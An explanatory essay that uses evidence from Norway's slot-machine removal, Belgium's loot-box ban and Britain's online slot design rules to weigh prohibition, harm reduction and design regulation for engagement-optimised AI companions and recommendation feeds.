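# What drug and gambling policy shows about regulating AI products built for engagement

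## Addiction, engagement and three ways to regulate them

An AI companion is a chatbot that keeps up a personal or emotional relationship with a user over many conversations. A recommendation feed is a stream of posts or videos that a model picks for each user by predicting what that person will watch, click or respond to. Some people spend far more time on these products than they would like, and governments have begun to regulate them with tools from drug and gambling policy, including bans for minors, compulsory limits, warnings, and rules on how the product may work.

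Researchers have spent decades measuring what happened after drug and gambling policies took effect. How far their findings can guide the regulation of AI products depends partly on what "addiction" means and on what a company is doing when it builds a product for "engagement".

### What doctors mean by addiction

Doctors use the word "addiction" more narrowly than most people, who might say they are addicted to chocolate, email or crime dramas. The American Society of Addiction Medicine's *Definition of Addiction*, last revised in 2019, describes a treatable, chronic disease in which people use substances or engage in behaviours that "become compulsive and often continue despite harmful consequences".

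Behaviours can qualify as addictions, but psychiatrists recognise very few that do. They diagnose from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, and gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction that is a full diagnosis in both. American psychiatrists classed it as an impulse-control problem until 2013, when the DSM-5 put it in the same category as alcohol and drug disorders (Allache, Auriacombe and colleagues, *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction*, 2026).

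Video gaming is only partly accepted as an addiction. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a person with gaming disorder as someone who has impaired control over gaming, gives it priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues or plays more despite bad consequences. The pattern must also do significant damage to family life, education, work or another important area, normally for at least twelve months. The American Psychiatric Association's *Internet Gaming* page describes the condition as a proposal for further research, under which a patient would need five of nine symptoms within a year. The proposal does not cover social media or smartphones.

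Neither diagnostic manual includes a disorder of social media use. Brand, Antons and colleagues (2024) list problematic social media use among several behaviours that may turn out to be addictions, which is about as far as the field has gone. Research on chatbots is less advanced. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviewed 48 publications and noted that neither manual has an established disorder of chatbot use. In a viewpoint article, *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, the psychiatrists Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use within the framework of behavioural addiction, partly because clinicians have seen vulnerable users become seriously unwell. However, a critical review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people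 get attached to AI*, found that research has not yet shown a distinct behavioural addiction.

Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that they used "dependence", "addiction" and "reliance" interchangeably, sometimes without defining them. Nearly all the studies were surveys, and most collected data at only one point in time. Vasiliu tries to separate the terms with a pyramid that has problematic use at the bottom, dependence above it and addiction at the top. But he also describes dependence as a reliance that need not involve any loss of control or clear impairment, so it is odd to place it above problematic use, which he defines by impairment or distress.

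This makes estimates of chatbot addiction less reliable. Vasiliu cites a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe in which 32.7% showed "addictive patterns" of chatbot use, and a study of Chinese adolescents in which "AI dependence" rose from 17% to 24% in a semester. For gaming, by contrast, a 2017 study of adults in four countries estimated that 0.3% to 1.0% of the general population might qualify for a diagnosis, according to the American Psychiatric Association's summary. Some later studies found higher rates. Students are not the general population, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The questionnaires probably measure different things. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found that researchers often adapt their scales from ones for smartphones or social media, and that some scales they develop themselves may confuse emotional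 dependence with relying on a tool to get work done.

### Heavy use, compulsive use and harm

Heavy use is measured in hours, messages or money. Harm is damage, such as debt, lost sleep, a failed exam or a neglected child. Compulsive use continues despite harm to the user and the user's wish to cut down. A publicist who spends all day on social media for work is a heavy user but may be content. A man who loses his rent money in one evening at a casino and never goes back has been harmed but is not gambling compulsively. A student who repeatedly deletes an app because it is ruining her sleep, then reinstalls it, is using it compulsively, even if her total hours are ordinary.

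Clinicians insist on these distinctions for behavioural addictions. Allache and colleagues write that frequency or amount is never enough; there must also be significant distress and impairment. The distinctions may matter even more for chatbots. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) observes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in how someone copes with distress. Logging minutes of use would not distinguish these cases.

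Instagram users tend to overestimate how addicted they are, according to Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood's survey of 1,204 American adults. Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* reports their conclusion that habit rather than addiction drives most excessive use. Overestimating addiction was associated with more blame, which users directed at themselves as well as at the platform, Nature Asia (2025) reports. If Anderson and Wood are right, much unwanted scrolling is more like nail-biting than heroin addiction, and a small obstacle at the right moment might reduce it more than treatment would.

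Regulators don't have to wait for a diagnosis. Clinics in many parts of the world were already treating people for gaming disorder when WHO added it to its manual, the ICD-11. The manual also has a separate entry for "hazardous gaming", which, as GamesIndustry.biz's *WHO makes gaming disorder diagnosis official* explains, covers play that raises the risk of harm to the player or to others. Public health policy often addresses risk across a whole population. But a regulator does need a clear idea of the target. A cap on hours restricts the contented publicist as well as the sleepless student, and it would not have helped the man at the casino.

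### How a product is optimised for engagement

Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product to raise measures of use, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. In an invented example, the managers of a video app choose to measure minutes per user per day. Engineers build a variant that plays the next video automatically. They show it to 100,000 users picked at random, while another 100,000 keep the old version. After two weeks, users with the old version average 40 minutes a day and those with autoplay average 42. The company keeps autoplay, and the engineers start on the next variant.

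After a few hundred rounds of this, the product will be very good at holding people, even though nobody set out to make it compulsive. Demanuele and Arai, in *AI companions*, list two familiar results in social media: notifications that pull users back, and endless scrolling that removes the natural places to stop. With AI models, engineers do not have to think of the variants. Training a model on a measure of use shifts it towards whatever outputs raise that measure, including ones nobody would have thought to propose.

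Engagement metrics such as time spent don't distinguish use that people value from use they regret. Someone who opens an app meaning to watch for ten minutes, stays for fifty and goes to bed annoyed adds as much to the total as someone who spends fifty minutes on a documentary and is glad of it. Similarly, a chatbot that settles a worry in three messages scores worse than one that keeps the worry going for thirty. A company can easily record what people do in the moment, but to account for what they would want on reflection, it has to ask them and give their answers some weight.

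Averages make this worse because heavy users have a disproportionate effect on them. If 95 of an app's 100 users spend 20 minutes a day on it and the other five spend five hours, those five account for 1,500 of the 3,400 daily minutes, or 44%. A change that lengthens their sessions by a tenth, without affecting anyone else's, raises the average by more than 4%. It would easily pass the test, even though the people whose use went up are the ones most likely to have wanted less.

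Engagement has some value as a measure, because people return to things they value and a product that everyone regretted would eventually lose its customers. Companies can also track longer-term outcomes, such as whether users are still satisfied after a year. A business that charges a flat monthly fee has less reason to increase the time users spend, since each chatbot reply uses computing power. Still, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, see no apparent economic incentive for AI companies to encourage users to disengage, and they argue for regulation on that ground.

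### Prohibition, harm reduction and design regulation

Prohibition bans supplying or using a product, either for everyone or for a group, such as the ban on selling cigarettes to fifteen-year-olds. Harm reduction accepts that use will continue and tries to make it less damaging. A night bus, for example, doesn't reduce drinking, but it keeps some drinkers from driving home. Design regulation sets rules for the features of the product itself, such as requiring child-resistant caps on painkiller bottles. For software, the equivalent might be a rule on speed, autoplay, memory or notifications.

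Each approach rests on assumptions that could be wrong. Prohibition assumes that people who lose the product will not find something as bad or worse. Harm reduction assumes that the protection it offers outweighs the harm from any extra use it encourages by making the product seem safe. Design regulation assumes that a particular feature causes much of the harm, and that the manufacturer will not invent another with the same effect. Its advantage is that the product stays on sale, so users have less reason to go elsewhere.

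Real policies usually combine these approaches. Norway banned slot machines in 2007 and from 2009 brought in a smaller number of new ones, as Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen describe in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (2021). The new machines required a personal card that enforced a maximum loss and let players bar themselves from play. Norway therefore introduced a ban, a mandatory limit (a cap that the user cannot switch off) and a self-exclusion scheme within a couple of years, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered.

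### Total consumption and substitution

The total consumption model, an old idea in alcohol research, has a large influence on how governments choose among these policies. Under this model, harmful use in a population rises and falls with the population's overall use. One proposed social explanation is that where most people drink a little, alcohol is always available, refusing it is awkward, and heavy drinkers have plenty of company. Engebø and colleagues note that some studies support the model for gambling too.

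If the model holds, measures that reduce everyone's use will also reduce the number of people with serious problems, so it makes sense to inconvenience many users. If it doesn't, a policy can lower average use by deterring casual users while the worst-affected people carry on as before. That is a real possibility for AI companions, because harm may depend more on who the user is and what the chatbot does than on total use across the country, and evidence from alcohol can't settle whether it does.

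The other complication is substitution, in which users move to another product when one disappears or becomes less attractive. How often this happens depends on what else is within reach. Engebø and colleagues distinguish physical access to a game from social access (whether friends and family approve) and cognitive access (whether the rules are easy to grasp). A rival app is a very close substitute if it is on the same phone, friends already use it and it works in much the same way.

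A hypothetical town shows how this can affect a ban. Its residents spend 1,000 hours a week on gambling machines in shops, losing €10 an hour, and 500 hours on betting apps, losing €15 an hour. The council bans the machines, but residents still use a few in back rooms for 50 hours a week. Of the other 950 hours, 380 (40%) move to the apps.

| Per week | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
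| Hours on machines | 1,000 | 50 | −95% |
| Hours on apps | 500 | 880 | +76% |
| All gambling hours | 1,500 | 930 | −38% |
| Money lost | €17,500 | €13,700 | −22% |

The council can truthfully announce that machine gambling has fallen by 95%. But losses, a rough measure of harm, have fallen by 22%, which is a much smaller improvement, though still a worthwhile one.

The result depends on the share of displaced hours that move to the new product and how harmful that product is compared with the old one. Each hour off the machines saves players €10, and each hour that moves to the apps costs them €15. The ban therefore breaks even when two-thirds (10/15) of the displaced hours move, and it increases losses if more do. Had the apps cost players only €5 an hour, the ban would have cut losses even if every hour had moved. Substitution can also be harmless or even beneficial, for example if a teenager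 gives up a chatbot and goes to football practice.

### What makes an evaluation convincing

Governments seldom assign laws at random, so researchers mostly rely on natural experiments, in which they study the effects of a real change, such as a new law, by comparing times, places or groups. The simplest version compares outcomes before and after the change, which can mislead because outcomes might have shifted anyway. Suppose calls to a gambling helpline in one province fall from 200 a month to 150 after a reform, while calls in a similar province with no reform fall from 200 to 170 over the same months. Researchers would then attribute about 20 of the 50-call drop to the reform. This assumes that calls in the two provinces would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers can partly check by looking at earlier years.

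A comparison group is especially important when studying compulsive behaviour, because much of it goes away by itself. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* (2026) cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement in several activities was often temporary. If researchers recruit people at their worst and survey them again a year after a law passes, many will have improved even if the law had no effect.

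The outcome measured should also be harm, or something close to it. Hours and participation rates are easy to collect, but they can fall much faster than harm, as in the invented town. For gambling, researchers can look at debts, requests for treatment or scores on established problem-gambling questionnaires. Measuring harm is harder for chatbots and feeds because there is no agreed diagnosis to count and existing scales measure different things. Sleep, school results and distress are probably safer outcomes to use than an "AI addiction" score. Even for gaming, the American Psychiatric Association says research is mixed on whether people who meet the proposed criteria are in worse health than other players.

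Finally, evaluations of a ban need to check whether users moved to other products. A study that follows only the banned product will nearly always find that the ban worked. In Norway, Engebø and colleagues surveyed people about bingo halls and foreign gambling websites as well as slot machines, so they could detect a move from one to another. But they asked whether people had gambled in the past year, not how much they had lost or whether gambling had harmed them, and they had no comparison country without the ban.

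## Norway's removal of slot machines and Belgium's ban on loot boxes

Norway removed slot machines from shops and bus stations on 1 July 2007. Loot boxes, the paid random rewards in many video games, work like slot machines, and Belgium's gambling regulator declared them illegal gambling in 2018. Four years later, most of the top-earning phone games in Belgium still sold them. Because loot boxes stayed on sale, Norway's ban is the better guide to what people do when a product they use compulsively disappears. Belgium's ban mostly shows what stops a ban from working.

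### How Norway took out the machines

Rossow's *Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway* (2014) describes how slot machines spread in the 1990s, when the government let in more operators and the machines began to take banknotes instead of coins. By 2001 more than 100 private companies ran about 19,000 of them in grocery shops, shopping centres and other public places. Players staked 8.6 billion kroner on the machines that year and 27.8 billion in 2005, about two-thirds of all the money Norwegians staked with domestic operators, according to *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits and the influence of the ban*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. Stakes are much larger than losses, though, because they include winnings that players feed back into the machine.

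In 2003 the Norwegian government set out to give Norsk Tipping, the state gambling company, a monopoly on slot machines. The private operators sued, and the state did not finally win until April 2007. Meanwhile, the government banned banknotes in the machines from July 2006. It also barred change machines from the same premises, so a player who ran out of coins had to go elsewhere for more. A year later the government removed the slot machines, although bingo halls kept some similar games. Norsk Tipping tested replacement terminals in two counties from autumn 2008 and introduced most of them from 2009. It planned about 4,000, a fifth of the old number, and players could use them only with a personal card that capped their losses.

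The lawsuit split the reform into steps at least a year apart, so researchers could study the banknote ban before Norway removed the machines.

### Where the players and their money went

Engebø and colleagues combined telephone surveys of 28,251 people from 2005 to 2018 and used a statistical model to estimate how many had played each type of game in the past year.

| Gambled in the past year on | 2005–07 | 2008–13 | 2014–18 |
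|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or the new terminals | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Anything | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |

Slot play almost vanished. The fall was larger than the table shows, because the 18.7% is an average over three years in which slot play was already dropping, and the model's estimate of the share for 2005 alone is between 20% and 25%. Bingo halls and foreign websites each gained only 0.6 percentage points after the ban.

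The fall in overall gambling is harder to explain. More than nine in ten slot players also gambled on something else, so if they had only given up slots, the share of Norwegians who gambled at all would have fallen by less than 1.5 percentage points, but it fell by almost six. Engebø and colleagues think some players may have given up gambling altogether, or gambling may have been becoming less popular for other reasons.

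Participation figures can also hide substitution, because someone who goes from playing bingo twice a year to twice a week counts as one player in both periods. This seems to have been more common than the surveys imply. According to SINTEF, stakes in commercial bingo halls rose from 1.7 billion kroner in 2005 to 4.0 billion in 2008, while the number of players rose only modestly.

Losses are a better guide to harm than stakes. Engebø and colleagues report that gamblers lost 11.7 billion kroner in 2005, 45% of it (about 5.3 billion) on slot machines. By 2008 the total was 7.9 billion. Losses on everything else must have risen by about 1.5 billion kroner, offsetting more than a quarter of the earlier slot losses. Inflation and ordinary growth probably account for some of that rise, but the figures probably leave out foreign websites, as SINTEF's do. Even so, Norwegians were losing a third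 less in 2008 than in 2005, which is a big change for any public health policy.

### Whether fewer people had gambling problems

*Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (Lund, 2009) provides the most direct evidence on harm. This panel study surveyed 1,293 adult slot players shortly before the ban and again about four months after it. After the ban, they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems. The most active players and those at risk of problems also cut down, so the effect was not limited to casual players. Lund found no sign of an illegal market in machines or of a move to other games. Other gambling also fell, perhaps because people who stopped going to the kiosk for the slot machine also stopped buying scratch cards there.

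Four months may have been too short for players to find the bingo halls. The panel also had no comparison group, and gambling problems often ease without any change in the law. In late 2009, SINTEF resurveyed people from its 2007 and 2008 surveys, and about two in three of those who had been at risk no longer reported any symptoms.

SINTEF's surveys of the general population are weak evidence that the ban failed, although they are sometimes cited for that claim. They found problem gambling in 0.7% of people in 2007 and 0.8% in 2008, but each survey had about 3,500 respondents, so each percentage represents roughly 25 people. SINTEF pointed out that the rate would have had to halve or double for the change to be statistically significant. The 2007 survey also took place in February, seven months after the banknote ban, so comparing the two surveys misses any improvement that ban had already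 produced.

Other surveys used the Canadian Problem Gambling Index, a questionnaire on which a score of three or more indicates at least moderate risk. The share of people scoring that high was 5.5% in 2005, 4.3% in 2007 and 3.6% in 2008. It rose to 4.4% in 2010, after the new terminals arrived, and fell to 3.0% in 2013. Most of these changes are what one would expect if the reform had an effect. But Engebø and colleagues warn that the surveys differed in whom they covered and how they collected answers, and Rossow notes that response rates fell sharply.

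Calls to the national gambling helpline fell by nearly 70%, from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008. Gambling losses fell by about half that percentage, which suggests that harm fell faster than gambling. Rossow says interest in the helpline may have been fading anyway because it was no longer new.

SINTEF also interviewed 22 former slot players who had or once had a gambling problem. Five had quit before the ban. Nine said the ban had made them stop or cut down considerably, and some of them were glad they could go out in public without feeling drawn to a machine. The other eight were gambling as much as before or more, on internet slots, bingo machines, poker or bingo. All 22 had answered newspaper advertisements, so these proportions are a poor guide to problem gamblers in general, but a ban that reduces gambling on average can still leave some of the worst-affected people no better off.

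### The banknote ban and teenagers

The cleanest study of the reform covers its smallest step, a ban on feeding banknotes into slot machines. Hansen and Rossow (2010), in *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines*, surveyed about 20,000 school students aged 13 to 19 in each of 2004, 2005 and 2006. Little changed between 2004 and 2005. After the ban, students played slot machines 20% less often, the share who played frequently fell by 26%, and the share with gambling problems fell by 20%.

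Two surveys before the change make it less likely that the fall was part of an existing trend. The samples were large enough to pick up changes in a small group, but there was no comparison country. Rossow's summary of the evidence also reports no change in problem gambling among adults after the banknote ban, although turnover and helpline calls fell. The banknote rule left all the machines in place and the games unchanged. If making it more awkward to pay reduced problem gambling among teenagers by a fifth, a modest design rule can achieve a good part of what people usually expect from a ban.

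Removing the machines had less clear effects on teenagers. Hansen's doctoral thesis, *Game over?*, used school surveys from 2002 to 2008 and found that overall gambling fell after both steps, but problem gambling did not follow the same pattern. Hansen suggests that other changes in the gambling market may partly explain this. Across the surveys, though, when teenagers as a whole gambled less, the heaviest gamblers also cut down, as the total consumption model predicts.

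Publication bias is another reason for caution. In *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, McAuliffe, Edson and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 studies of safer gambling products and rules and found some evidence that researchers had been more likely to publish positive results. They concluded that none of the measures had unambiguous evidence to support it.

### Other explanations for the fall

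Norway's neighbours offer a rough comparison for judging the reform's effect. Engebø and colleagues note that gambling participation also fell in Sweden and Denmark, while it rose for a time in Finland and Iceland. Norway's decline was steepest from 2005 to 2007, when the government was changing the rules, whereas Sweden's was more gradual. That timing supports the reform as a cause, but it doesn't show how much of the decline came from the ban rather than from the banknote rule or the intense public debate about gambling addiction, which may itself have put people off.

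The telephone surveys had very low response rates: about 10% in June 2010 and 4% in an identical survey ten years later. This affects estimates of trends less than estimates of levels, provided the same kinds of people refuse each year. That is hard to be sure of, because the share of respondents reached on mobile phones rose from 29% to 94% during the study. Engebø also works for Norway's gambling regulator. Turnover figures confirm the collapse in slot play, but these limitations make the smaller changes, such as the extra 0.6 points for foreign websites, much less certain.

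Few other countries have evidence that could help settle the matter, because governments rarely remove gambling once they have allowed it. Rossow told the Nordic Welfare Centre that there were only four real examples of restriction to study, including Norway's.

The reform very likely reduced how much Norwegians gambled and lost. It probably also reduced gambling problems among adults, but the size of that reduction is uncertain.

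### Slot machines come back on the phone

The improvement was not steady. Norsk Tipping launched online casino games in 2014 to win players back from foreign websites, and mobile phones soon made such games available everywhere. The share of people scoring three or more on the Canadian index rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 4.5% in 2019, about where it had been just before the ban. *Omfang av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2022* (Pallesen, Mentzoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that it then fell to 2.9% in 2022, although only 26% of the people approached took part.

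The later fall followed tighter rules on foreign operators, including a 2021 ban on their advertising. Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising* reports a University of Bergen study in which the group with the most severe gambling problems had halved. The advertising ban may not explain the whole fall, because Norway was also making it harder to pay foreign gambling companies in those years.

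The replacement terminals brought in 82 million kroner in 2025, less than 1% of what Norwegians lost gambling, according to *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), a report by the gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet. The state's online casino had 400,000 players that year, about double the number in 2020. First-time calls to the helpline rose by 44% in 2025, and online casino games accounted for nearly the whole increase. These games were the main or only problem in 422 calls. Callers named only foreign operators in 273 of those calls and only Norsk Tipping in 15.

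A fair criticism of Norway's ban is that it covered only one device, and its benefits shrank as a close substitute spread. Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems* reports that slot players went from a majority of the gamblers seeking treatment to a third, and that sports betting, online games and lotteries quickly filled the gap. Some observers conclude that the ban failed, but a fall in the number of slot players would raise every other group's share of patients even if those groups didn't grow. Smartphones would also have brought online casinos to Norway whether or not supermarkets still had slot machines.

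### Belgium's loot boxes

A loot box is a virtual package that a player buys without knowing what is inside. It might contain a star footballer for the player's team or, much more often, something of little use. As with a slot machine, the player pays, waits a few seconds for a random result and can immediately pay again. People who spend more on loot boxes tend to report more gambling problems, though this may be partly because people with gambling problems are drawn to them.

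In 2018, Belgium's Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes counted as gambling under existing law, so companies that sold them without a gambling licence could face criminal prosecution. Some well-known companies removed their loot boxes.

In *Breaking Ban* (2023), Leon Xiao published his plan in advance, then examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium and found that 82 still made money from random rewards. Among games rated suitable for children aged 12 and over, the share was 80.2%.

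The ban may still have had some effect. Xiao had no equivalent count from before 2018, and he counted games rather than measuring players' spending or harm. A list of top earners may also exaggerate non-compliance, because a game that removes its loot boxes is likely to earn less and may drop off the list. Xiao sees this as a drawback of the ban, since games from companies that ignored the law could replace games from companies that obeyed it. He also worries that parents who had heard about the ban would wrongly assume that their children's games were safe. Where companies blocked Belgian players, he found the blocks easy to get around, and the most dedicated and highest-spending players could be expected to do so.

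Xiao's study drew wide media attention in August 2022, and Belgium's justice minister accepted its findings. *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work* reports that the companies behind two popular games, Roblox and *Empires & Puzzles*, had taken steps to comply by mid-September. If publicity about one researcher's work could prompt these changes, a few prosecutions might have achieved much more.

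The Gaming Commission instead called for a debate on whether to let companies offer some loot boxes under set conditions, because a general ban is "difficult to enforce". By December 2024 it had decided that a ban was not desirable, according to Xiao's project page *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*. A month later, in a case against Apple, an Antwerp court ruled that paid loot boxes are illegal in Belgium. It referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice, but the parties settled before that court could rule. A bill before the Belgian parliament, dated 24 November 2026, would explicitly name loot boxes in the gambling law. Its sponsor says the problem lies in enforcement and legal grey areas, according to 4Nieuws' *Lootboxes* (2026). A clearer definition would help with the grey areas, but enforcement would still require someone to check the games.

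### Why Norway could enforce its ban

A slot machine in a supermarket is easy to see, an inspector can have it removed, and the shop owner can't update it overnight into a slightly different product. The companies that ran the machines operated in Norway and had to obey its courts. After the removal, only the state company could legally operate slot machines, so a machine from anyone else was plainly illegal. The monopoly also let the government decide how many terminals to install and how they would work, without having to persuade or police many businesses.

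Norway has found foreign gambling websites much harder to control than slot machines, which suggests that it succeeded in 2007 more because of the nature of the machines than because its regulators were unusually good. It has banned payments to unlicensed operators, banned their advertising and blocked 238 websites. Even so, Lotteritilsynet estimates that foreign companies took about 1.9 billion kroner from Norwegians in 2025, or 13% of the whole market. The regulator thinks the payment ban has probably done the most to move players to the Norwegian operators. In its surveys, the share of online casino players who last played on a foreign site fell from 44% in 2022 to 18% in 2023 and 10% in 2025. But the regulator switched from telephone interviews to web panels in 2023, so it is unclear how much of the fall is real.

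The payment ban works through banks, which are far fewer than gambling websites and much easier to hold to account. Belgium's Gaming Commission could similarly have concentrated on Apple instead of hundreds of developers around the world, since all 100 games that Xiao examined reached players through the App Store. Xiao doubts that any country can eliminate loot boxes completely, and he advises other countries against a blanket ban. He may well be right that some would always remain, but a ban that left them in ten of the top 100 games would be much more effective than one that left them in 82. AI companions pose much the same problem, because many of the companies are abroad, an app is easy to alter, and users can often reach the service through a website if it disappears from the app store.

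Norway is now considering its own rules on loot boxes. Pallesen and colleagues found that 8.3% of Norwegians had bought one in the six months before their 2022 survey. In October 2026 the regulator suggested three ways to bring loot boxes under gambling law (Wagner, 2026, *Norwegian Gaming and Foundation Authority Proposes Ways To Classify Lootboxes as Gambling*). Fossum (2026), in *Kommentar*, dismissed the government's plans as symbolic politics that would be impossible to enforce and might give people a false sense of security. This criticism is very close to what Xiao found in Belgium.

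The European Commission has proposed a narrower ban. Its proposed Digital Fairness Act, presented on 11 November 2026, would stop games from selling loot boxes to players under 18, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026). The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on the text, and it is not yet clear how many games would count as aimed at minors.

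## Britain's rules on the design of online slot games

Online slot games remain legal in Britain, but in October 2021 the Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling there, banned several features that made the games faster or made it easier to keep playing. Among gambling rules, these are the most similar to restrictions on autoplay and endless feeds, such as California's rules for social media.

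The regulator chose slots because people lost more on them than on other online games. When it announced the rules, the Gambling Commission (2021) put average spending at £67 a month per slots player, compared with £45 for betting on real events and £36 for casino products. Slots revenue, which is what players lose after prizes, also nearly doubled from £1.56 billion in the year to March 2016 to £3.00 billion six years later, according to *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2023), an impact assessment by the UK's culture ministry (DCMS).

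### The banned features

Autoplay let a player set up to 100 spins to run automatically. The Commission worried that people lost track of their gambling during autoplay, and that they could run several games at once. Players now have to start every spin themselves.

Each spin must also last at least 2.5 seconds. Online slots previously had no minimum, and faster games allow more bets per hour, though the new limit still permits 1,440 spins an hour. One academic response to the consultation objected that 2.5 seconds was too short for the excitement of one bet to fade before the next. The Gambling Commission's *Online games design and reverse withdrawals* concedes that the figure does not mark a "safe" speed. The regulator took the figure from the rules for physical slot machines.

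Turbo buttons and "slam stops" let players cut the animation short and see the result sooner. Stopping the reels by hand could also give players the false impression that their timing affected the outcome.

Finally, games may now celebrate a payout only if it is larger than the stake. Many slot games take bets on several lines at once, so a £1 spin might pay out 40p. Games could previously mark this with the music and flashing lights of a win, although the player had lost 60p. The Gambling Commission thought this misled people about how they were doing and could put them in an excited state associated with harm.

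These rules covered existing games as well as new ones, because exempting existing games would have left most of the false celebrations in place. The Commission has been more lenient with physical machines. It will ban turbo and slam-stop features on new machines from June 2027 but exempt machines already in use (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*).

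### How strong was the case against autoplay?

Only 29% of consultation respondents supported the autoplay ban, and operators complained that the evidence was thin. The Gambling Commission then surveyed 190 people who had used autoplay. 42% said they lost track of their gambling while using it, 32% found it harder to stop, and 45% had spent more than they intended. But 45% also said it helped them budget, because they had to set a maximum loss before the spins began.

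In the survey, 58% said autoplay had made them play faster than they intended, but operators' records showed that sessions with autoplay had slower spins and slightly smaller stakes on average, though they lasted longer. One supplier found that players with higher risk scores used autoplay for a smaller share of their spins. The Gambling Commission acknowledged that it could not show cause and effect, but decided that autoplay's possible harm outweighed its benefits, partly because operators could offer budgeting tools without it.

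A Swedish online casino later ran something closer to an experiment, adding autoplay to 40 slot games and leaving 40 similar ones without it. The amount bet on the games with autoplay rose to about 7% to 9% above the level predicted from the other games, but the effect on losses was unclear. Some of the extra betting may have come from players who switched from the games without autoplay, in which case total gambling rose by less. Autoplay probably increases gambling, but this evidence doesn't suggest that removing it would greatly change the behaviour of people with serious gambling problems.

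### Shorter sessions, but more of them

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compared data from a sample of gambling companies for the six months before and after the rules took effect.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million | +20% |
| Share lasting over an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% | −0.9 points |
| Sessions over an hour, per month | 2.54 million | 2.70 million | +6% |
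| Spins in six months | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion | +3% |
| Online accounts losing over £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% | −0.2 points |

After the rules took effect, the share of sessions that were long fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, but their number rose because total sessions grew from 32.6 million to 39.2 million a month. These figures imply that long sessions increased from 2.54 million to 2.70 million a month, or by 6.4%. The Commission gives 6.1%, presumably from unrounded figures.

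The share of long sessions could have fallen without anyone cutting a session short. If the original sessions had stayed the same and the 6.6 million extra ones had all lasted under an hour, the share would have dropped to 6.5%, below the 6.9% that the Commission found.

Spins per session fell from about 182 to 155, but it is unclear where the extra sessions came from. Existing players may have split their gambling into shorter sessions, in which case the rules might have given them more chances to stop, without many of them stopping for long. Or many casual players may have arrived, each playing briefly, and the habits of existing players might not have changed at all.

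The loss figures have a similar weakness. The share of accounts losing over £1,000 a month fell by about a tenth, but a 12% increase in the number of active accounts would have cancelled that out. The figures also cover all online gambling, and one person can have several accounts. The share losing more than £50 a month only fell from 26.7% to 26.6%, so any improvement was mostly among people with large losses.

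Intensity per session means how long someone plays, or how much they stake or lose, in one sitting. Total use also depends on how often they play. Lower intensity could protect someone who loses their rent money in one evening, even if the country gambles more overall. It does much less for someone who loses a moderate amount every night for a year. Under the total consumption model, rising total use would be a warning sign even if the average session got shorter. A ban on autoplay in video feeds could have the same result, with users closing the app sooner but opening it more often.

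### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The average session became less intense after the rules took effect, but the figures don't show that the rules were responsible. The "before" period covered mostly summer and the "after" period mostly winter. Britain's last lockdown had ended in July 2021, and the Omicron variant arrived in December. Gambling companies were also improving the software they used to spot players at risk, and some had introduced their own limits on stakes. The Gambling Commission lists most of these complications itself, but its executive summary still credits the rules with "a positive impact on play intensity".

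The rules could also have looked weaker than they were because some players in the "before" group were probably using slower games already. In April 2020 the industry had agreed to adopt 2.5-second spins and remove turbo buttons and slam stops, according to *Gambling Commission Consultation on Online Slots Game Design and Reverse Withdrawals* (Alaeddini, 2020). And because the main slot rules took effect together, nobody can tell from these data whether the autoplay ban did more than the speed limit, or whether either did anything alone. That makes the results hard to apply to video feeds, where autoplay is the feature at issue.

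The assessment is better at detecting side effects. The Gambling Commission had feared that players would respond to slower games by betting more per spin or playing for longer, and before the rules took effect, it planned to check for both. A large shift of either kind would probably have shown up in a sample of more than 430 million sessions. The share of spins staking more than £2 fell from 3.9% to 3.3%, and average session length also fell. Players reported playing several slots at once less often, and the Commission found no evidence that leisure gamblers enjoyed the games less. These results are useful because companies often warn that added friction will spoil a product for everyone.

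Several outcomes that the Commission had hoped would improve did not. Players were no better at keeping to the time they had planned, and reports of binge gambling were stable. The Commission could not tell whether problem gambling had changed, because the national health survey used different methods in 2018 and 2021.

Online roulette and blackjack could have served as a useful comparison group, because most of the design rules did not apply to them until 17 January 2025, according to Wiggin's *Key guidance/information from the Gambling Commission*. Researchers could have checked whether sessions of those games also got shorter after October 2021. Players might have moved from slots to roulette, which would have made the comparison less reliable, but the Gambling Commission found no sizeable rise in revenue from other gambling products.

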